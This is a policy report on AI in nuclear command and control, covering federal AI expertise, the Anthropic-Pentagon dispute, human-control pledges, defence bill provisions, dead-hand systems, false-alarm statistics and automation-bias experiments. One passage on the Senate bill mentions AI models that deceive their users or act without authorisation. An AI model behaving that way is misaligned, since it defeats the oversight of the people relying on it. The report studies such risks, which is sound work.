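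Any agreement with Russia or China about AI in nuclear forces would need arms control staff from the State Department. The department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus in a 2025 reorganisation, and it now has a Bureau of Emerging Threats. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* urges Congress to establish both this bureau and CAISI in law and increase their funding, to protect their work from political turnover. The institute supports the administration, so its concern about turnover is not a partisan complaint.

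Congress can call on GAO's auditors and the Congressional Research Service's analysts. At hearings on NNSA's 2027 budget, some members raised cuts to nonproliferation staff and other workforce problems. The Congressional Research Service's list of the main subjects members raised at five of these hearings includes plutonium production, construction costs, Iran and nuclear testing, but not AI. AI may have come up in passing or in closed session, but it evidently wasn't a priority for the committees that control NNSA's money.

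### Why the shortage persists

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of experts who can find, reduce and respond to AI risks to national security work outside the federal government. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of them. Others work in universities, nonprofit groups and federally funded research centres such as RAND. The finding rests on interviews and public records, so it may undercount experts at secretive agencies such as the National Security Agency. Still, the government's best-known evaluation team has about 20 people, which makes it hard to doubt that most of these experts work outside government.

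Pay is the most obvious reason the government struggles to recruit AI experts. Top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, while federal salaries stay within six figures. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the government has trouble recruiting model testers because they can easily earn more elsewhere. He suggested bringing them in for short tours of duty.

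Short tours in government face other obstacles. Many AI researchers hold stock or options in their employers, and conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell, which is a large sacrifice for a few months' work. A law that lets outside organisations lend staff to the government excludes for-profit companies. Agencies can hire company researchers as consultants, but consultants are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months.

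Work on nuclear weapons also requires a security clearance. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take six months to more than a year. Most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and those who haven't become US citizens can't get a clearance. Past drug use can also disqualify people or discourage them from applying. NIST requires US citizenship for CAISI jobs too, although the work is unclassified.

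The US federal government has advertised more than 56,000 technical jobs since 2016 and explicitly asked for AI skills in fewer than 3% of them, according to TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, though few employers asked for such skills in some of those years. Agencies may also struggle to keep the experts they hire. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people for an "AI Corps" in 2024, and a number of them have since resigned or accepted an offer to leave.

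Higher pay and faster clearances would still not produce many people who know both AI and nuclear operations. Nuclear officers learn their work inside secret organisations, while AI researchers learn theirs in universities and companies that have no reason to teach nuclear operations. O'Brien and colleagues heard in interviews that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a security field are exceedingly rare, and specialists from two fields usually need longer to develop a common technical language than a crisis would last. The interviews focused on cybersecurity and biosecurity, but the gap is probably at least as wide for nuclear operations.

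### Can the government check what companies tell it?

Many analysts conclude from this shortage that the government has to take AI companies at their word. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) says technical expertise is concentrated in a handful of companies, with the government "playing catch-up". The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) says agencies need to be able to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances. Such reliance is dangerous for nuclear systems. If a vendor says its software rarely raises false alarms, and nobody in the buyer's office can design a test to check, the office has only the vendor's own test as evidence.

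Government teams do find faults in frontier models. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic have both listed vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found in their models. A government evaluator needs enough good people and access from the company, but it doesn't need to match the company's whole research staff. In the United States and Britain that access is largely voluntary, and CNAS expects voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness.

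A government can also have the knowledge and fail to use it. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the restrictions took it offline. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. More staff at CAISI wouldn't have changed that, because neither federal agencies nor AI companies have a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

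AI companies also depend on governments. CNAS notes that the companies lack national security expertise and have little commercial reason to manage such risks in the national interest.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government had a dispute with Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers, over who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

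In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using an authority that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) describes as normally reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move.

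The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

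The Pentagon argues that a military can't depend on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with an operation. The appeals court's majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in limits, together with the unresolved contract dispute, could make it unreliable for military use. This concern would be greater in nuclear command, where an order from the president must always get through. Supporters of the Pentagon can also argue that elected governments, rather than companies, should decide which lawful weapons a country uses.

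Anthropic argues that it was open about its limits and that the government punished it for defending them. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, argued that a contractor that openly enforces its own limits is not the kind of supply-chain risk the law was meant to cover. Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon could have bought from another company without blacklisting Anthropic, and a restriction the buyer knows about in advance is much easier to plan around than a hidden fault.

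Neither of Anthropic's two limits mentions nuclear weapons, and no public information indicates that Claude is used in NC3. The dispute is some evidence of how much the military depends on terms that companies set, but it is poor evidence that the government can't check companies' claims, since both sides understood the restrictions. OpenAI's quick deal suggests that the Pentagon can replace a supplier of general-purpose AI, though it has few to choose from. Replacing a model inside a nuclear system would be slower, because the new model would have to pass all the same tests.

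The government may also have lost expertise because of the quarrel. Transformer attributes Burns's removal from CAISI partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If people are ruled out for having worked at a company the administration dislikes, the government will have even fewer qualified candidates to choose from.

### The laboratories' own expertise

The nuclear weapons laboratories are the best evidence that the government has AI expertise. Contractors run them for NNSA, and their scientists have simulated nuclear explosions on the world's largest computers for decades. One interviewee told O'Brien and colleagues that understaffing was less acute at the national laboratories and that they had more AI expertise than most people realised, though they too had trouble recruiting. Baweja, Jain and Evans (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* that when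 NNSA's international security office wanted advice on AI, it drew on 15 laboratory experts from nuclear engineering, cyber and physical security, insider threats, human factors and machine learning. Few other institutions could have assembled that group from their own staff.

The laboratories also work with AI companies. A partnership between Los Alamos and OpenAI gave the national laboratories access to the company's o-series reasoning models. NNSA also has its own exascale supercomputer, which can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Partnerships like the one with OpenAI make the laboratories less dependent on companies for knowledge about their models, because laboratory scientists can test a model on problems its developer isn't cleared to see and learn things about it that the company doesn't know. But they also make the laboratories more dependent on models that someone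 else trained, and a laboratory that builds its research around one company's products has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

The Energy Department wants to go further through the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up scientific research with AI. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the programme's director, Darío Gil, was still asking Congress for more money a year after it began. The programme should give the laboratories more experience with AI, but its purpose is scientific discovery, which is a different job from checking the software in a warning centre.

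The laboratories belong to the Energy Department, but the Pentagon runs early warning and most of NC3, where some of the greatest risks lie. A Livermore physicist who understands how language models fail has no say in what STRATCOM buys unless someone asks. NNSA's ability to supervise the laboratories' work is also limited, since its field offices for the three weapons laboratories lost 25 of their 244 budgeted posts in 2026.

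### Britain and the other nuclear states

A government can hire more expertise than the United States has at CAISI, as Britain has done. ABC News puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The two figures are consistent once CAISI's loan is counted, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff.

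The institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and often finds weaknesses that other agencies miss, according to Transformer. This evidence concerns frontier AI in general and doesn't show that anyone at the institute advises the Ministry of Defence on Britain's nuclear submarines.

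These findings can't be assumed to apply to China, Russia, France, India or Pakistan. Even in the United States, the most open of the five states that Saltini compared, the number of people who understand both AI and nuclear operations is unknown. Outsiders know less about China, Russia and France. Saltini's comparison did not include India or Pakistan, which may face a different form of the problem because most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. A government that relies on foreign models would find it just as hard to check a vendor's claims and would have less power to make the vendor answer.

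## The rule that a human decides on nuclear use

Governments have agreed that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons more often than they have agreed on any other rule for AI in nuclear forces. In the 2026 survey of American practitioners, 96% chose this rule as a red line. But governments word it differently. Some versions cover only the final order, while others also cover the warnings and advice that lead to it.

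### What governments have promised

| Commitment | Key words | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | Warning and advice as well as launch; ending nuclear use as well as starting it | Executive policy, which a later president can replace |
| US-UK-French statement, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in all such actions | Much the same | Political pledge with no means of checking |
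| Biden-Xi understanding, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision alone | Joint affirmation by two leaders, not a treaty |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | How weapons function, how crews authenticate orders, and human action in carrying out the president's decisions | Statute, but a statement of policy with no penalty |

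The word "informing" in the Nuclear Posture Review is important because it extends the requirement for human involvement to missile-warning centres, which inform the president's decision. But the review doesn't define "critical" or "in the loop", so an officer who reads an AI's assessment and forwards it could count as in the loop even if she had no way to spot a mistake in it.

The United States, Britain and France used nearly the same words in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and described the commitment as long-standing policy. Britain also promised in its 2022 defence AI strategy to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of any AI in its strategic systems.

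The United States had less success getting other countries to adopt the wording. In February 2023 it included a similar sentence in a proposed international declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed later that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged Russia and China to match the American, British and French pledge.

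China has affirmed a narrower version of the rule. When President Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not mention the actions that inform that decision, so China could let AI write its warning assessments without contradicting anything Xi affirmed. The understanding also has no definitions or procedure for checking compliance.

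Congress put a version of the rule into law in December 2024. The defence act for fiscal 2025 protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is something a person has to do, so the principle seems to rule out a system that launches unless an officer cancels it. But the principle concerns how the military carries out a decision the president has already made, and the act makes no official responsible for enforcing it. The act's main advantage over the Nuclear Posture Review is that a president can't repeal a statute.

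The other five nuclear-armed states appear to have made no comparable formal pledge about AI. Russia's nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for its president. India's, published in 2003, allows only the civilian political leadership to authorise retaliation. Pakistan gives authority to a National Command Authority headed by the prime minister. These rules specify who decides, but they don't limit the use of software in preparing the decision. Israel doesn't confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no public doctrine.

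North Korea's position is the most worrying. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but if an attack endangers the command system, the law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following plans made in advance. "Automatically" may mean that officers would carry out standing orders, with no machine involved, but the law doesn't require anyone to decide at the time whether to strike.

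### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a stricter American rule as part of the annual defence bill. *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would forbid the secretary of defense to use AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Three Democrats and a Republican had sought such a ban in 2023, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, drafted the new wording, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it largely unchanged.

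The ban is stronger than the 2025 policy because it uses "may not" instead of "should". It would also apply to a simple launch machine with fixed rules as well as to modern AI, because the bill's definition of autonomy includes anything that makes a particular action automatic.

The exceptions are wide too. The ban applies "except as may be provided in another statute", although Congress can always override one law with another. More importantly, the whole section covers only lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Software that judges whether missiles are heading for the United States is neither, so it would probably be exempt. The section also must not prevent the rapid deployment of military AI in a crisis or war, even though its limits would matter most in a nuclear crisis. Its drafters describe it as temporary, until the technology needs less oversight.

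For the systems it covers, the bill would turn much of the Pentagon's existing review process into law. A senior official would have to verify each system before prototyping or formal development and again before it entered service, and each verification would expire after three years. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would have to ensure that the system worked in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Tests would cover unexpected behaviour and vulnerability to hacking, and later changes to the system would also need testing. Systems that could do little harm if they failed would face lighter requirements. The bill could give the testing office much more work, while the Pentagon's budget request, Liang points out, would cut its funding by two-thirds.

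The bill would also create a central record of AI incidents, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines use to learn from near misses. Units would have to report malfunctions, odd behaviour and any case in which AI selected a target the commander didn't intend, even if nobody fired. A record of near misses would be especially useful for nuclear forces, for which learning from real accidents would be too dangerous. But the record has the same scope as the ban, so if AI warning software raised a false alarm and an officer caught it, nobody would have to report it.

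Another section of the U.S. Senate bill could close part of that gap. It covers companies that have AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a developer that does. They would have to notify the secretary of defense within 72 hours of learning of an acute national security risk, including one from a model that deceives its users or acts without authorisation. The duty isn't limited to targeting, so it could apply to a model in a warning centre, but the company would first have to notice the problem.

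The committee left out a limit on nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, had introduced a separate bill on 2 June to ban the use of AI for targeting nuclear weapons. Without such a limit, the Pentagon could let AI choose which cities, bases or silos a weapon would hit, as long as a person gave the order to launch. One practical argument against a broad ban is that machine learning already processes many of the satellite images that American targeting depends on. A narrower rule could allow AI to process images but not to select targets.

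Gillibrand voted against the whole defence bill, which passed the committee 18 to 9, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)*. So did Mark Kelly and Elissa Slotkin, who had also proposed rules for military AI. Because the bill was so large, their votes aren't evidence of what they thought about the AI section.

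The House committee's much looser version told the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. On 5 June, President Trump had ordered a rewrite of that directive. Liang attributes the Senate's sudden interest to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

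The compromise text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Carter (2026) reported in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* that it meets the president's request for defence spending but leaves out a further $350 billion that the White House wanted. The launch ban, the testing rules and the incident record come from the Senate committee's bill, and the compromise may not keep them. The 2025 statement of policy stands unless Congress repeals it.

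### What human control requires

Officials often answer worries about AI in nuclear systems by promising, as General Cotton did, to keep a human in the loop. It is a reasonable answer if four things are true:

- A person makes the decision that matters, and doesn't merely confirm one that software has in effect already made.
- The person has enough time to think about it.
- The person has independent information, meaning some evidence that didn't pass through the same software.
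- The person can refuse, and the weapons stay where they are if they do.

If any of these is missing, a person's approval gives little protection against a faulty system. Yet the official commitments mostly cover the first, and don't guarantee a minimum time for the decision or a second source of information. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly argues that human launch authority needs operational safeguards to be meaningful.

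The details of this rule are becoming more urgent. In March 2026 STRATCOM's commander described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyse vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) and warns that the speed AI allows could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the decisions based on them. The commander's statement is not evidence that AI is making those plans or decisions.

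### An AI-written warning assessment

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar readings and writes the assessment that officers read to the president. The assessment reports a probable attack, with the number of missiles and their likely targets. No government has confirmed using AI this way, but the tools now in development could plausibly be extended to do it.

A person still decides in this case, because the president can order retaliation, wait or do nothing. But an assessment of "probable attack" could lead to a different decision from one of "unexplained launches".

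The president would still have little time to decide. A faster assessment might add a minute or two to the ten available, minus any time officers spent checking it. Making land-based missiles less ready to launch could also give the president more time, but the U.S. Senate bill would forbid the Pentagon to reduce their alert level in fiscal 2027. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this reinforces an existing ban. Supporters of high alert argue that missiles ready to launch are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, which helps deter one.

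Independent information is the hardest condition to meet. An error in the system that combines the satellite and radar readings can undo the benefit of having separate sensors. To prevent this, officers could see the original readings through a separate channel, or a second team could make its own assessment before seeing the AI's. Both options require staff, and the second team would have to finish in time.

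The president can clearly refuse to retaliate, but it is less clear whether an officer in the warning centre could hold back an AI assessment she doubted, or would have to pass it on and note her doubts. A rule for human control should settle this in advance, because if only the president can overrule the software, the person with the least time to examine its assessment has to catch its mistakes.

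### An AI-drafted target list

Planners prepare most nuclear options long before a crisis. If AI drafted a list of targets in peacetime, people could spend months checking it against other intelligence and reject anything doubtful. This use looks much safer than an AI-written warning when judged by how much time people have, what independent information they can check and whether they can refuse.

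A president in a crisis chooses from a few prepared options and can't review hundreds of individual targets. Whoever approved the target list, perhaps years earlier, has in effect already chosen them. If that person accepted most of the AI's suggestions without looking closely, nobody has properly decided what to hit, even if a human decides to launch. The danger grows if a war goes differently from the plan and commanders need new options within hours. They would then be under the same time pressure as a warning centre, but without the two independent kinds of sensor it relies on.

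The Senate committee's bill might cover an AI-drafted nuclear target list, since it applies to AI that helps validate targets. But it limits this to "lethal targeting engagements", and lawyers could disagree about whether a stored plan counts as one. A rival bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), is clearer about recommendations. It covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". It would hold a named commander accountable for each engagement or type of engagement, however much the AI contributed. It would also require the system to give its operators feedback on the quality of its data, which would help them notice recommendations based on poor evidence. But it might not cover a planning program that isn't part of a weapon system.

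The American-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows what can go wrong when people approve targets quickly. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Palantir's Maven system had helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds, although many people worked at once and planners had probably prepared some targets beforehand.

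The causes of the Minab strike are still disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

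Even if Amodei's answer is accurate, it leaves the main questions open. If the press reports are right, a person approved the target, but the information was old and the warnings didn't stop the strike. Human control would then have failed because there was no good information and no working way to refuse. Even if AI had no part in the error, the case would show that human approval alone isn't enough to catch a bad target. Nuclear planning normally allows far more time than a fast air campaign, so Minab is more comparable to choosing nuclear targets during a war than to choosing them in a peacetime plan.

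### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Perimetr system, also called Dead Hand, shows how a machine can take over most of a nuclear decision while a human remains in the loop. It monitored for signs of a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, if it detected such signs and couldn't reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-level official operating the system. It was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the leaders.

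So a human official might still have made the last decision, but with little time and perhaps no information except what the system provided. Silence from Moscow could have meant that the leaders were dead or only that the communication links had failed. The official could have refused to act, which was a real safeguard, but it depended entirely on one person doubting the system at the moment it was designed to be trusted.

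A fully automatic version would fail all four conditions once someone had switched it on. A leader who switches it on is deciding how to respond to an attack that hasn't happened, without knowing whether the alarm that sets off the system will be genuine. Its defenders could reply that the leader decided in advance, much as a president approves a war plan in peacetime, but a war plan still needs an order before it is carried out.

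Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs a dead hand of its own. They first warned in 2019 that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to respond, which might tempt an enemy to strike first. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI but said that year that nuclear command was the "one area where I pause". A less drastic answer is to rely on submarines at sea, which could retaliate later without a machine making the decision. The case for a dead hand is strongest if an attack could destroy the leadership and its communications before any order reached the submarines, but backup command posts and clear rules of succession would reduce that danger.

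Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a different use of automation, in threats meant to win concessions. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are usually hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite a devastating reply. The target expects the leader making the threat to back down. If a machine would launch automatically once the target crossed a line, the leader could no longer back down, and the threat might become more believable.

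A survey experiment with British members of parliament and the general public tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more credible. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down. Including members of parliament makes the result more relevant to policy than a survey of the public alone.

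An automated threat may well be less effective in practice than in the survey. Respondents read that the threat was automated, but a real government would have to be convinced. Russia could claim to have built such a machine while keeping a hidden off switch, and proving that there was no switch would mean showing its enemies how the system worked. Respondents also couldn't consult allies, send private messages or look for a way to disable the machine, as a real government could.

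A real exchange in 2025 went differently from the British scenario. During an online quarrel, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Trump of the Dead Hand. In response, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. But Medvedev invoked an old retaliatory system and didn't set a specific red line, so the exchange was a much weaker test than the scenario.

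Automation would also endanger the state that used it. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a doomsday machine that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy committed a prohibited act. He accepted that it would be frightening and persuasive, but rejected it because it couldn't be controlled. A false alarm or a minor border clash could start a war that neither side wanted. Giving up control makes the threat believable but also reckless, which may be enough to deter most leaders from automating.

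Schwartz and Horowitz agree that such systems would be extremely dangerous, but argue that a state may be tempted by them anyway, particularly if it expects to lose a conventional war or wants to keep land it has seized. American, British and French promises of human control do not remove that temptation for Russia or North Korea.

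## AI in early warning and crisis advice

A president can keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still act on a false warning. AI could make this more likely by reporting an attack that isn't happening, overstating how strong the evidence is, or speeding up a crisis. It also makes evidence easier to fake. But AI could catch some of the kinds of errors that have put nuclear forces on alert, so the case against using it in early warning is weaker than the case against letting it launch weapons.

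### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, and none had detected any missiles. The alarm lasted about six minutes. In that time, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

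In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar made screens at American command posts show incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. But the displays at different command posts didn't match, and the sensors showed no missiles.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

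The American officers could check the warning against sensors that the faulty equipment hadn't affected. Petrov had less evidence, because ground radars would not have seen real missiles until later. He had to rely on his own judgement and his doubts about a new system. An officer who had watched the same system work perfectly for ten years might have had fewer doubts.

### Why a good detector can give mostly false alarms

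Suppose warning sensors pick up a million events, such as flashes of heat, and 100 of them are real attacks. If software recognises 99% of the attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 0.1% of the harmless events, it gives 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms are real.

The software in this example classifies 99.9% of all events correctly, but most of its alarms are false because harmless events are far more common than attacks. In general, if *b* is the share of events that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

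These numbers are invented, and the attack rate is far higher than the historical one, since no country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. If one event in a million were an attack, only about 0.1% of the same software's alarms would be real.

A second source of warning can help a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The figures in the table apply when the second source is as accurate as the first and officers act only when both agree.

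| Arrangement | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sources | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sources, with a tenth of false alarms caused by AI they share | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Two sources that always give the same answer because they share the same AI | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |

Even a small overlap in the software behind two warning sources makes their agreement much less reliable. If one false alarm in ten comes from a fault in the shared software, an alarm that both sources confirm has only a 50% chance of being real. An officer who didn't know about the overlap would put the chance at 99%.

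The United States uses two physically different kinds of sensor to guard against false alarms from causes such as sunlight on clouds, but this doesn't help if one AI model misreads the data from both. AI products from different contractors could also share a fault if they used the same underlying model or were trained on the same data. Buyers would need to know whether products overlap in these ways before treating them as independent sources.

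Requiring two sources to agree also increases missed attacks, in the example from one in 100 to about two in 100. A government that fears a surprise attack may therefore accept more false alarms, particularly if it depends on missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground.

Political tension also changes the calculation. If an enemy has threatened to attack and one event in 100 is real, the same alarm from a single source is real about 91% of the time. Officers are right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but false information about the crisis can therefore make them trust a false alarm.

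### Do people follow bad advice from a machine?

Officers could catch many false alarms if they questioned the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how roughly 9,000 adults used AI advice in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

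People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same is true of officials, a short introductory course on AI could make them trust it more than they should.

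But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants also got only about 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them about 50%, so listening to an adviser was often sensible.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that measured mistakes more directly. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9% of the time. Because the advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimate that about 8% of cadets and 18% of the public followed it when it was wrong.

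That is encouraging, though training may not be the only reason. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. They were also volunteers, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

People in both groups of the experiment also appeared to have the opposite problem, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust of AI. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, which suggests that the 45% includes people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

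Accidents have been attributed both to failures in automated systems and to people overriding systems that were right. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths in two accidents in 2003. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Telling officers to distrust software would therefore not be enough.

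The experiments did not test whether an officer might overlook an attack because the software raised no alarm, a danger that is especially important for early warning. Participants also worked alone for a few minutes with nothing at stake, whereas warning officers work in trained teams. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Warning software that worked well for years could likewise increase this bias among the officers who monitor it.

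The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that an adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished. This is sensible if the claims about testing are true, but a contractor's exaggerated claim could make officers more likely to accept a bad warning.

### Less time and more to read

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, focuses on the leader's own thinking. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on technology and security, argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by worsening human blind spots, speeding up escalation and giving decision-makers too much information.

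Slovic is known for research on psychic numbing, the tendency for concern about each life to weaken as the number of victims grows. A briefing tool could make this worse if it presented millions of expected deaths as one figure in a table of options. It could also show the president more intelligence than anyone could read in ten minutes. Leaving most of it out would solve that problem, but the software, or whoever set it up, would then determine which intelligence the president sees.

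The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that commanders under pressure might receive algorithm-written menus of options that leave out more creative human solutions. The existing Black Book also limits what a president is likely to consider, but people wrote it in advance and could argue about what to include. A menu generated during a crisis would get much less scrutiny, and an option to wait or telephone the enemy could be left out without anyone having decided to remove it.

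AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that leaders are unlikely to let AI make nuclear decisions or to follow its advice blindly, because people who reach high office trust their own judgement too much to hand over the most important decision of their lives. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which were for AI for nuclear decisions. The study would miss secret projects, but it is some evidence that China is not rushing to automate these decisions.

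Self-confidence gives less protection when a leader doesn't know that advice came from AI. A president might refuse to ask a chatbot whether to retaliate, but accept a general's briefing that relied on AI at several earlier stages. AI Frontiers accepts that AI can mislead people in such ways and enables weapons that leave less time to respond. It says hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors, could cut decision time to less than ten minutes. When rushed, leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, many of the most dangerous American proposals came in the early days, and President Kennedy's advisers had time to discard them.

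### What happened when language models played nuclear crises

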